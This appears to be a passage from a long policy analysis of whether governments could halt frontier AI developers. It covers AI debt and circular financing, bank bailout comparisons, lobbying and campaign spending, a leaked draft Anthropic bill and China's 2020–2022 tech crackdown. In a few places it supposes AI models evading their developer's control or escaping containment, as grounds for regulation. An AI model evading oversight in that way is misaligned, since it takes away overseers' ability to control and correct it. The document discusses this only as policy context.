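Suppliers expect to receive the money Anthropic has promised them, and some have borrowed or invested on that basis. Forkast, a news site, describes $71 billion of debt that does not appear on Anthropic's balance sheet. Separate companies borrow the money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover part of the loss on about $30 billion of that debt if the chips are worth less than expected.

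The same companies may also be a developer's investors, suppliers and customers, which critics call circular financing. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders and also its largest commercial partners, according to the financial data firm PitchBook (2026). According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon had invested $8 billion by 2025 and has agreed to lend Anthropic more as Amazon delivers computing power. Anthropic can then use Amazon's money to pay Amazon for computing. With circular financing, a fall in demand would hurt a company like Amazon as an investor, a lender and a seller at once, although the arrangement does not make the computing worthless.

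OpenAI has committed itself to even more: nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years, much of it to companies that also invest in OpenAI, according to a January 2026 letter described in *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. In Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*, Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, explains how trouble at OpenAI could spread. Companies like Microsoft and Meta buy chips partly because they fear being left behind, so they might buy fewer if OpenAI faltered. The chips are also collateral for billions of dollars of loans, and they would lose value if demand fell.

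Suppose, with invented numbers, that lenders are owed $7 billion on loans secured by chips worth $10 billion. If the government stops one developer and its competitors lease the chips at a slightly lower price, the chips might still be worth $8 billion, which is enough to cover the loans. If it halts all frontier development and nobody else wants so many chips, they might be worth only $5 billion, and the lenders could lose $2 billion. The risk of contagion is therefore a serious argument against suddenly halting all frontier development, but a fairly weak one against stopping a single company.

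Many companies now run their software on one developer's models, much as hundreds of smaller banks relied on Continental for services. These companies can switch, but they first have to test the new model and often rewrite instructions designed for the old one. A shutdown would disrupt customers much less if they kept a second supplier ready.

### Where the comparison fails

A bank can collapse in a week because it promises to repay depositors on demand with money it has lent out for years at a time. AI developers have no depositors, and although their investors can refuse to provide more money, they cannot all withdraw what they have already put in. A government that stopped a developer would therefore usually have months to deal with the financial consequences.

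Banks also had much more debt relative to their capital. In 2008 a typical investment bank had assets worth 30 to 40 times its capital, according to a November 2025 article in Mind Matters. At 40 times, a 2.5% fall in the value of its assets would make it insolvent. Most large technology companies had little or no such borrowing when the article appeared, so they could survive losing what OpenAI owed them. The contrast has since weakened. Chip-lease debt has grown, and in October 2026 Meta was spending more cash than its business brought in, according to *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026).

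A government also has more choice about what to stop. It can withdraw one AI model and leave the developer's others on sale, whereas a bank that cannot pay its creditors is insolvent as a whole. According to a headline on EconoTimes, Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, which is about $3.7 billion a month. An order removing models that earned a third of that for three months would lose Anthropic about $3.7 billion in revenue. It raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so the loss would not threaten its survival. If an order stopped all its sales for a year, Anthropic would still owe suppliers about $71 billion and could use up most of the money it raised.

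Withdrawing a model from sale would be enough if the danger came from customers misusing it. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, because the developer could still run the model internally and use it to build the next one. A government worried about that would have to restrict research and training, which would cost the company more and might make investors doubt its future.

If only one developer has failed or been reckless, competitors can usually replace it. They are less able to replace it if it failed because customers were losing interest in AI, since that would hurt them too.

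### The dispute over an OpenAI backstop

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government could guarantee borrowing for AI chips and data centres. She said such a "backstop" could sharply reduce financing costs, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Lenders charge less interest when they can turn to the government for repayment, as the depositors did in the example above.

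Friar withdrew the suggestion that evening, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". Sacks, then still advising Trump, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier model developers and that "if one fails, others will take its place" (exchange reported in Newsio, 2025). Altman agreed that a company should fail if it made mistakes it could not fix. A day later, unnamed officials said that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

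Jason Furman also rejected the comparison with banks. *OpenAI's Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble* (Harikrishnan, 2025) summarises an interview in which he said that AI companies were "not banks" and that a collapse would probably resemble the end of the dot-com boom, which led to a shallow recession. He advises OpenAI part-time, though his conclusion does not flatter the company. He worried more about public shareholdings, because a government that buys shares in a company appears to promise to rescue it.

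Warren was less reassured. She pointed out that OpenAI had asked the White House for tax credits and loans for AI infrastructure months before Friar spoke. In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, she suggested that the company might be deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to step in.

A developer can benefit from looking too big to fail even if it never needs a bailout. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that this is OpenAI's main gain, because the appearance attracts investors and makes politicians nervous about withdrawing their support. He doubts that the government would bail it out. The government rescued carmakers in 2008 and 2009 largely to save jobs in politically important states, and it rescued the defence company Lockheed in 1971 because the armed forces needed it. But OpenAI employs few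 people, mostly in California, and a crash would make AI look less important to national strategy. Other companies could also use its data centres, and voters dislike the industry.

Leicht is less convinced by Sacks's claim that competitors would simply take over, because OpenAI has become so closely identified with AI that its failure could frighten investors away from them too. If he is right, a president who had promised no bailout for any one company might still feel pressure to save the industry. The FDIC made a similar promise to let large depositors take losses, but abandoned it when a large bank got into trouble.

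### Where the matter stood in late 2026

Nobody had tested the promise by the end of November 2026. As technology shares fell around the world in October, Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed a "systemic" risk to the economy. In early November Kevin Hassett, head of the White House's National Economic Council, accepted that some AI companies were heavily in debt but said that richer ones might buy into any that got into trouble, according to TMTPost, a Chinese news site. Investors were still willing to pay for a leading developer. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on their first day of trading, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

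Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) sought a firmer commitment, asking Democrats to reject public money for the AI industry under any circumstances. Such a promise could reduce the 16% problem in the banking example, but only if investors believed Democrats would keep it during a crash.

Some critics think a bailout has already begun. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists federal tax credits, government purchases of AI and a $1 billion loan to reopen a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft. These measures help companies that are growing, so "subsidy" describes them better than "bailout". But they show that the government wants the industry to expand, which is relevant to whether it would order the industry to stop.

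Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules or protection from competitors. They count a large bill on energy and construction permits, which the Senate passed in November and sent to the House, as a covert bailout. They also object to a decision by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, to exempt some data-centre debt from its rules. The exemption could spread AI losses more widely among investors and make the industry more like the banks of 2008.

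The administration has been less consistent about liability, which determines who pays when a model causes harm. In September Bessent said the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). On 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that the limits would protect developers from paying for attacks like the one on Hugging Face, while the White House presented them as an update to ageing rules. If the limits do cover such attacks, developers will have less reason to prevent them, even if the government never rescues a company.

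## Lobbying, campaign money and voters

AI companies spend heavily to influence the legislators and officials who decide how far to restrain them. In the decision rule, P is what these people stand to lose politically by acting. Companies try to raise P, but voters can lower it. If enough voters want a developer restrained, officials gain by acting and P becomes negative.

Companies influence the government in three main ways. They pay for lobbyists and election campaigns, they control technical information that officials need, and they exchange staff with the government, so a regulator may have worked in the industry or hope to work there later.

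### How an industry can outweigh the public

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit, an outcome now called regulatory capture. Established companies especially want rules that keep out new competitors, and politicians supply these rules in return for votes and money. The rules harm the public, but each person loses too little to organise against them.

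Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule would cost four AI developers $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 200 million adults. The public would gain $2 billion and the developers would lose $800 million, so the country would be better off overall. But each developer has a reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would give up a day's work to campaign for a $10 benefit.

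American airline regulation was a clear case of capture. President Carter chose Alfred Kahn, the economist who had written about regulators' sympathy for existing companies, to reform the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled routes and fares. According to the R Street Institute, Kahn found capture so entrenched that he thought only abolishing the board would help passengers. Congress abolished it even though most large airlines had opposed deregulation, which shows that even a deeply captured system can be reformed.

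Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the politics of corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and finds that managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters paid little attention. Legislators deferred to the managers' expertise, and few journalists questioned it. Managers had much less control over the rules on executive pay, an issue that angered voters. If AI follows this pattern, developers should get the rules they want most often on technical details and least often on anything that becomes an election issue.

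### What the companies spend on lobbying

The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Most of the figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), two analyses by Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics.

| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
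| Meta | 26.3 | Nearly 6 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | About 3 |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | Under 3.6 | 2.0 |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), so its first-half total is an upper limit for 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that it spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026. The largest companies also lobby about child safety, patents and much else, so their totals overstate what they spend on AI lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that clients of all kinds paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

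Lobbying spending by the AI specialists rose again in the third quarter of 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the government watchdog POGO, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million together, 22% more than in the second quarter. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, puts the total at nearly $6 million but also calls it a record. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million.

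These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying cost well under a thousandth of its revenue. Rising spending is also weak evidence of rising influence, because companies lobby more when they feel threatened. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing research and drafting that a small staff cannot manage. If they are right, much of the lobbying money pays to give those legislators information.

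A company may be able to withhold information altogether. Garekar reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order that let developers choose whether the government reviewed their new models. Officials who rely on such reviews know only what a company agrees to show them, much as the FAA did with Boeing.

People have moved between the AI industry and the Trump administration. David Sacks, a technology investor, shaped the administration's AI policy while he and his firm held more than 400 investments in AI-related companies, according to Issue One. He had sold some of his best-known holdings, including Meta and xAI. The White House also appointed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen to an advisory council on AI. Such appointments bring in people who understand the technology, but they also give those people's companies access to officials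 that critics lack.

### California's veto and the law that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should write such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

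Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it judged a model by its size and cost, regardless of how people used it, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. A year later he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down, so the opponents of SB 1047 avoided the provisions that would have helped someone stop a dangerous model.

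Lobbying is only one possible reason for Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Nancy Pelosi and other prominent Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, as did some academic researchers who feared it would harm openly published models. A panel of experts that Newsom convened after the veto recommended starting with transparency. California also depends on income tax from the AI boom, which would have made a governor cautious even without lobbying.

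### The campaign to override state laws

After SB 1047, the industry looked to Congress for protection from state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Minkin, writing for Issue One, found that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of that year. In July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, after Republican governors and child-safety groups objected.

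In December Trump signed an executive order that gave the industry part of what it wanted by setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, though Issue One calls this order a moratorium. New York and Illinois joined California in passing laws on frontier AI.

Culpepper's theory fits this sequence well. The companies lost a recorded vote on a prominent issue and did better when the decision moved to a few people in the White House. But Trump had favoured light regulation from the start. He revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025, before most of the lobbying that Minkin counted. Companies also reasonably object to following many different sets of rules.

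The industry could also appeal to the rivalry with China, which makes restraint look unpatriotic, as Glickman, Kak and Myers West argue. Lobbyists can make this appeal without persuading anyone that the technology is safe.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

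The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the bill did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. An order would last 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

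The bill would also override some state laws, including SB 53, and prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If so, the law would strengthen Anthropic's control of information.

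Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had put its published proposals into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see them in that form. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He defended the role of the courts as a guard against abuse of a substantial power, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that officials could never use the power. He said the thresholds for deaths and damage came from California law and that Anthropic was willing to reconsider them.

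Critics thought commercial interest motivated the draft. Hashim suggests, more specifically, that Anthropic wanted protection from a government that had already treated it harshly. After officials suspended its models in June, the company could sincerely fear both dangerous AI and arbitrary officials. The draft also contained useful provisions on company security and on AI systems that escape containment. It had not won Anthropic any change in the law by the time it leaked, so it is better evidence of what a developer wants than of what lobbying can achieve.

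### Do developers want the rules they ask for?

Sacks called Amodei's September appeal for a slowdown "regulatory capture". The accusation is consistent with Stigler's theory that companies seeking regulation usually expect to profit from it. A company's request for rules is therefore little evidence of its sincerity until someone works out whom the rules would burden.

Anthropic's draft does not fit Sacks's accusation very well. According to Rijo, it sets thresholds of 10^25 training operations and $500 million in revenue, so it would not apply to most newcomers. Its weaknesses would mainly limit the government's power over large developers, including Anthropic's closest competitors. The draft looks more like an attempt to make regulation predictable for all frontier developers than to keep others out.

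OpenAI's record supports the sceptics more. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and its president, Greg Brockman, later became a major donor to a political network that wants light regulation. Brockman and his wife gave their own money, and a company can consistently want federal rules while opposing state ones. But a company gives up far less by calling for regulation in general than by supporting a particular bill that would bind it.

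There is also evidence that Anthropic is sincere. It has offered access to outside evaluators without conditions and financed a campaign for stricter rules than much of the industry wants. Motives can be mixed, and the principled case for a law is not wrong just because some of its supporters profit. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of principle, while bootleggers supported them because the bans brought them customers.

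### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

Brockman's network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. It wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Both are networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats.

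Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure, more than $180 million, for what AI developers and a few wealthy donors contributed before the election. Not all of this money went to congressional races. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent, and both sides also spent money on state elections, according to Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not use the money for elections. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei himself gave $1 million.

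The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June even though his side spent more, so the result is poor evidence that money decides elections. It is also poor evidence that voters rejected regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, campaigned on AI safety too. The race may still have frightened legislators, because few would want an $8 million campaign against them.

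Sledge calculated shortly before the November election that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Observers told him this was because the companies had realised how unpopular AI was. Another possible reason is that AI donors copied the methods of cryptocurrency groups, which spend money on candidates who are already certain to win, as Molly White (2026) describes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. This rewards friendly politicians and produces an impressive success rate. The main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

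The advertisements gave voters little reason to think about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

Leading the Future's largest effort in a competitive general-election race was for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting her, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, though a bad year for their party could explain those losses even if AI played no part.

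Local votes are clearer evidence of what people thought. Stan reports that on the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These measures probably reached the ballot where opposition was already strong, but national polls show similar views. In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. Issue One cites roughly 80% support for rules on AI safety and data security, even if those rules slowed development.

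People who opposed local data centres mainly gave environmental reasons or worried about their quality of life, so their opposition does not amount to a demand to stop dangerous models. A politician can satisfy them by moving a data centre or making its owner pay for electricity, while training continues elsewhere. Support for safety rules is more relevant to whether voters would back a halt, but people give up nothing by expressing it in a poll, and it may weaken if a halt causes job losses. The election made opposing the AI industry less politically risky, but it did not show how voters would react to a halt.

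### Influence in an emergency

Lobbyists can block a law much more easily than officials can pass one, because a bill can fail in a committee, in either chamber or by presidential veto. They lose this advantage with an emergency order, which a few officials can issue under existing powers. The company then has to persuade those officials to withdraw the order or a judge to block it. Under the procedure in Anthropic's draft, officials would have to go to a judge first, though Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place.

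A company also cannot finance a campaign in the hours before an order, although officials may remember past gifts or hope for future ones. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more on lobbying than ever before, yet the government suspended the company's two newest models that same quarter. Anthropic was on bad terms with the White House, so the case shows only that lobbying may fail to protect a company that is out of favour.

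Personal access works faster, as when Boeing's chief executive called Trump about the 737 MAX. Trump called the AI warnings a hoax during a phone call with Huang, who was speaking at a conference. Neither call proves that the executive changed Trump's mind, but critics of the two companies had no similar access.

The developer's control of information probably matters most. Officials deciding whether to stop a model would need to know what it had done, whether copies existed and whether a less drastic measure would work. The developer's engineers might be the only people who could answer quickly. They could exaggerate how hard a shutdown would be, or reveal a danger nobody else had noticed.

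The developer's influence could depend on how much attention the public is paying. If the developer reports a danger privately, the decision whether to act is technical and unknown to voters, which meets Culpepper's conditions for strong business influence. If an AI system has already caused visible damage, officials may fear blame for inaction more than any company's displeasure.

An order against one model can take effect before lobbyists organise, and competitors may welcome it because they could gain that model's customers. A halt to all frontier development would have to last for months and would probably need money and new law from Congress. That would give developers, chipmakers and investors time to use every channel of influence they have, and more of them would share a reason to oppose it.

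## China's 2020–2022 crackdown on its technology companies

Chinese technology companies also lobby, but they cannot finance an official's opponent or count on an independent court to overturn an order. In late 2020 the Chinese government began cracking down on some of the most valuable private companies in the world, which it had shielded from foreign competition for years. The campaign is the best evidence of how much harm Beijing will do to a national champion, but it is much weaker evidence that Beijing would slow down Chinese AI.

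### Ant and Alibaba

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, told a financial conference in Shanghai that China's banks worked like pawnshops and that its regulators were stifling innovation. Ma also controlled Ant Group, which ran the payment app Alipay and was about to sell around $34 billion of shares in what would have been the largest initial public offering ever. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the offering. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had made the decision personally.

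Regulators had reasons for concern apart from the speech. Ant arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people, but banks and other investors put up about 98% of the money and so carried nearly all the risk. The day before the suspension, regulators published draft rules that would have required a company like Ant to supply at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank.

In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How China Regulates Tech*, Angela Huyue Zhang, the law professor who has warned about state shareholdings in AI developers, discussed Ant's valuation. She said that because Ant presented itself as a technology company, investors valued it at about $320 billion, roughly four times what it would have been worth as a financial company.

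On Christmas Eve the antitrust regulator announced, in a single sentence, that it was investigating Alibaba for making merchants choose between its platform and its rivals'. Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13% on the next trading day, a loss of over $100 billion. In April 2021 the regulator fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.79 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China, according to Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021). It was the largest antitrust fine China had ever imposed, but the shares rose by 7% because investors had feared worse. The announcement had cost shareholders about 36 times as much as the fine. Zhang thinks the regulator intended this damage, because it had never announced an investigation that way before.

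### Didi, tutoring and video games

Other agencies soon acted against other companies. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York at the end of June 2021, although Chinese regulators had suggested that it wait. Two days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the Chinese internet, opened a cybersecurity investigation into Didi (Zhang 2022, *Agility Over Stability*). It then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Existing customers could still book rides, but Didi could not sign up new ones until January 2023. In July 2022 the agency fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), a little over 4% of its 2021 revenue, for breaking data laws. Didi had already withdrawn its shares from the New York exchange.

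The government was harsher with private tutoring. Under rules of July 2021, companies that taught school subjects had to become non-profit. They could no longer raise money on stock markets or teach those subjects at weekends or in school holidays. New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed about 60,000 people. In August the video game regulator limited players under 18 to one hour a day, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Officials also approved no new games between late July 2021 and April 2022.

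### The cost and the retreat

The campaign cost technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value, according to The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, another interview with Zhang. Alibaba lost over 75% of its value. Rising American interest rates, a new American law that threatened to expel Chinese companies from US exchanges, and Covid-19 lockdowns that hurt the Chinese economy also contributed to the losses. The $1 trillion figure also exaggerates what the Chinese state gave up, because foreigners owned many of the shares. Alibaba's largest shareholder was SoftBank, a Japanese investment company.

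Early in 2022 the government began to relent. In March a committee under the vice-premier, Liu He, promised to finish dealing with the large internet platforms soon and to introduce policies that would help the stock market. A property slump and the lockdowns held economic growth to about 3% that year, below the government's target of around 5.5%. In July 2023 regulators closed the remaining cases by fining Ant 7.123 billion yuan and Tencent's payment business about 3 billion, and announced that the companies had corrected most of the serious problems in their financial operations. Including the earlier penalties on Alibaba, Didi and the food-delivery company Meituan, the fines came to about 40 billion yuan (less than $6 billion), and investors had lost more than 160 times that amount.

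The weak economy probably hurried officials' decision to stop. Liu's committee changed its tone while growth was faltering, 16 months before regulators closed the Ant case. Officials might also have stopped because they had what they wanted. Ant was restructuring, and China had a new data law and was tightening its antitrust law.

### Why regulators did so little and then so much

Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) attributes the campaign's abruptness to how information and orders move up and down the Chinese state. Top leaders are powerful but know little about any one industry. The regulators below them know more, but their careers depend on pleasing the leaders. For more than a decade, the leaders wanted technology companies to grow. The companies lobbied them and exploited divisions between agencies, while censorship muted public complaints.

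Regulators therefore left even large mergers alone. Many Chinese technology companies raised foreign capital through an offshore structure of doubtful legality, and the Commerce Ministry avoided reviewing deals involving this structure. Alibaba and Tencent could buy up competitors with little scrutiny, and China's leaders heard little about the problems that followed.

After the leaders stopped Ant's share sale, the same incentives that had discouraged regulators from acting against large technology companies encouraged them to act. Suppose an official thinks the leaders are 10% likely to welcome a case against a large company and 90% likely to resent it. If praise and blame matter equally to the official's career, the official does nothing. Once the chance of approval rises to 90%, the official opens the case, even though the evidence has not changed. The agencies change course together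 because they all watch the same few leaders.

Agencies then competed to show their loyalty and, with no strong courts to restrain them, went too far. Top leaders were slow to learn of the damage because nobody wanted to report it. Zhang sums up the system as hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Yeo's *HIGH WIRE*, a review in *Pacific Affairs*, adds that the three can reinforce one another. Erratic enforcement destroys investors' confidence, and the party-state then cites the weak market as a reason to intervene again.

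This account explains the timing of the crackdown well, but the choice of industries less well. It is also hard to disprove, because it attributes both a regulator's inaction and its severity to the same underlying problem. Zhang did make one testable prediction, telling Hendrix that Chinese regulation of AI would stay very lax "until something really bad happened".

### Control, risk, data and capital

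Many Western commentators saw the campaign mainly as the Communist Party asserting its power over private business, but this does not fully explain which companies it targeted. Some evidence supports their view. Ma had publicly insulted senior officials, and state-backed investors later took small stakes in subsidiaries of the technology giants. The Wall Street Journal also reported that politically connected people stood to gain from Ant's share sale, which encouraged talk of a factional struggle. But a desire to punish Ma would not explain the treatment of Didi or the tutoring companies. If the party had wanted to humble private business in general, it would also have gone after makers of batteries and electric cars, which it largely left alone.

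Zhang accepts that politics played a part but thinks the financial regulators sincerely feared that Ant's collapse could cause a financial crisis. That fear explains the action against Ant better than the actions against other companies. Data security explains the action against Didi, which held records of millions of people's journeys and might have had to disclose information to American authorities once it had listed in New York. In tutoring, where neither concern was very relevant, the government was worried about the cost of raising children and the advantage that richer families could buy. *High Wire* attributes many of the measures that looked random at the time to a wish to reduce inequality.

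Another theory is that Beijing wanted to move money and talent out of shopping apps and games and into strategic industries such as semiconductors. This explains which companies escaped the crackdown. Investors shifted towards what Chinese officials call hard technology, and in 2022 Zhang thought the campaign had given the government much more leverage to steer companies towards advanced research. By 2024 Zhang was more doubtful. Alibaba and Tencent were still among the Chinese companies best able to compete in AI, and they had shrunk while their American rivals grew rapidly. If the campaign was meant to strengthen China against the United States, it may instead have widened the gap between the two countries.

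No single motive fits every target. More likely, several agencies already had grievances against the companies they supervised, and the leaders' decision on Ant freed them all to act. The leaders may then have let the campaign continue for so long because none of the industries involved seemed essential to national strength.

### What follows for AI

The crackdown gives some reason to think that Beijing could be firm with an AI developer. Officials stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history two days before trading was due to begin. They damaged companies known worldwide as Chinese successes, and by the end of 2021 they had acted against nearly every large consumer platform in the country. A Chinese AI developer would be mistaken to rely on its fame or market value for protection, as Ma did.

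In the decision rule, however, the campaign is evidence about E and P, the economic and political costs that Beijing will bear. It provides little evidence about R, the cost of losing ground to rival states, because payment apps, taxis and after-school lessons added little to China's power relative to the United States. The government could restrain them without fearing that it would fall behind. With frontier AI, R may be the largest cost.

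Even the evidence about E is weaker than the trillion-dollar figure suggests, because the leaders do not seem to have known the cost in advance. If Zhang is right, they learned about it late and then drew back, so the crackdown does not show that they would knowingly accept the same cost again. Chinese officials now know what a sudden campaign does to investors, and they may be more careful with an industry they value more.

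Most of the companies also kept operating. People went on paying with Alipay and shopping on Alibaba while regulators changed how the companies behaved. Halting frontier training would mean giving up a capability. The closest precedent for that is tutoring, where the government deliberately shrank a whole industry and accepted the loss of jobs. This shows that Beijing can act against every company in a sector at once. But Chinese families were paying for tutoring to keep up with one another, so rules that applied to all of them left no family at a disadvantage. Beijing can't impose rules on American AI developers in the same way. If it halted only its own developers, China would lose ground to a rival, a loss it did not face in 2021.

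### How Beijing treats its AI developers

China has continued to discipline consumer internet companies since the crackdown, but it has not treated AI models the same way. Caixin Global's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) describes a list of 49 practices that the authorities have forbidden platforms to use, including manipulating rules and controlling prices. The authorities tested this approach on hotel and restaurant services from October 2025.

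In Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, Zhang and the management scholar S. Alex Yang say that China regulates generative AI lightly. They compare the Chinese government to a company like Apple, which sets the rules for a marketplace where other companies compete. In their account, Beijing helps the market grow, governs it, and then guards it by making it hard for valuable companies and people to leave.

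China regulates AI lightly but still controls what chatbots say. Wang and Gewirtz note that the state requires security assessments and tests whether models can anticipate Beijing's political sensitivities. Zhang's *High Wire* argues that American caution about regulating AI will discourage China from being strict, because China does not want to lose its competitive edge. Yeo doubts this, citing the Cyberspace Administration's stringent control of online content and Xi's insistence in 2014 that national security depends on cybersecurity. They can both be right, because China is strict about what a model may say but has been much less strict about how capable it may become.

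Beijing's restrictions on leaving China serve a similar purpose. When the government stops an AI researcher from travelling or orders Meta to give up Manus, it limits private freedom to keep knowledge in the country. These measures can be harsh, and Wang and Gewirtz report that people at Chinese AI developers complain bitterly about government overreach. But a government can impose them and still want its developers to advance as fast as possible.

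The ban on buying advanced Nvidia chips is harder to reconcile with that goal. Chinese developers wanted those chips, and going without them probably slows their work. The government accepted the delay to create demand for Chinese chips. So Beijing will accept somewhat slower progress at the frontier if it expects to be more self-sufficient later, but it has not yet accepted slower progress for the sake of safety.

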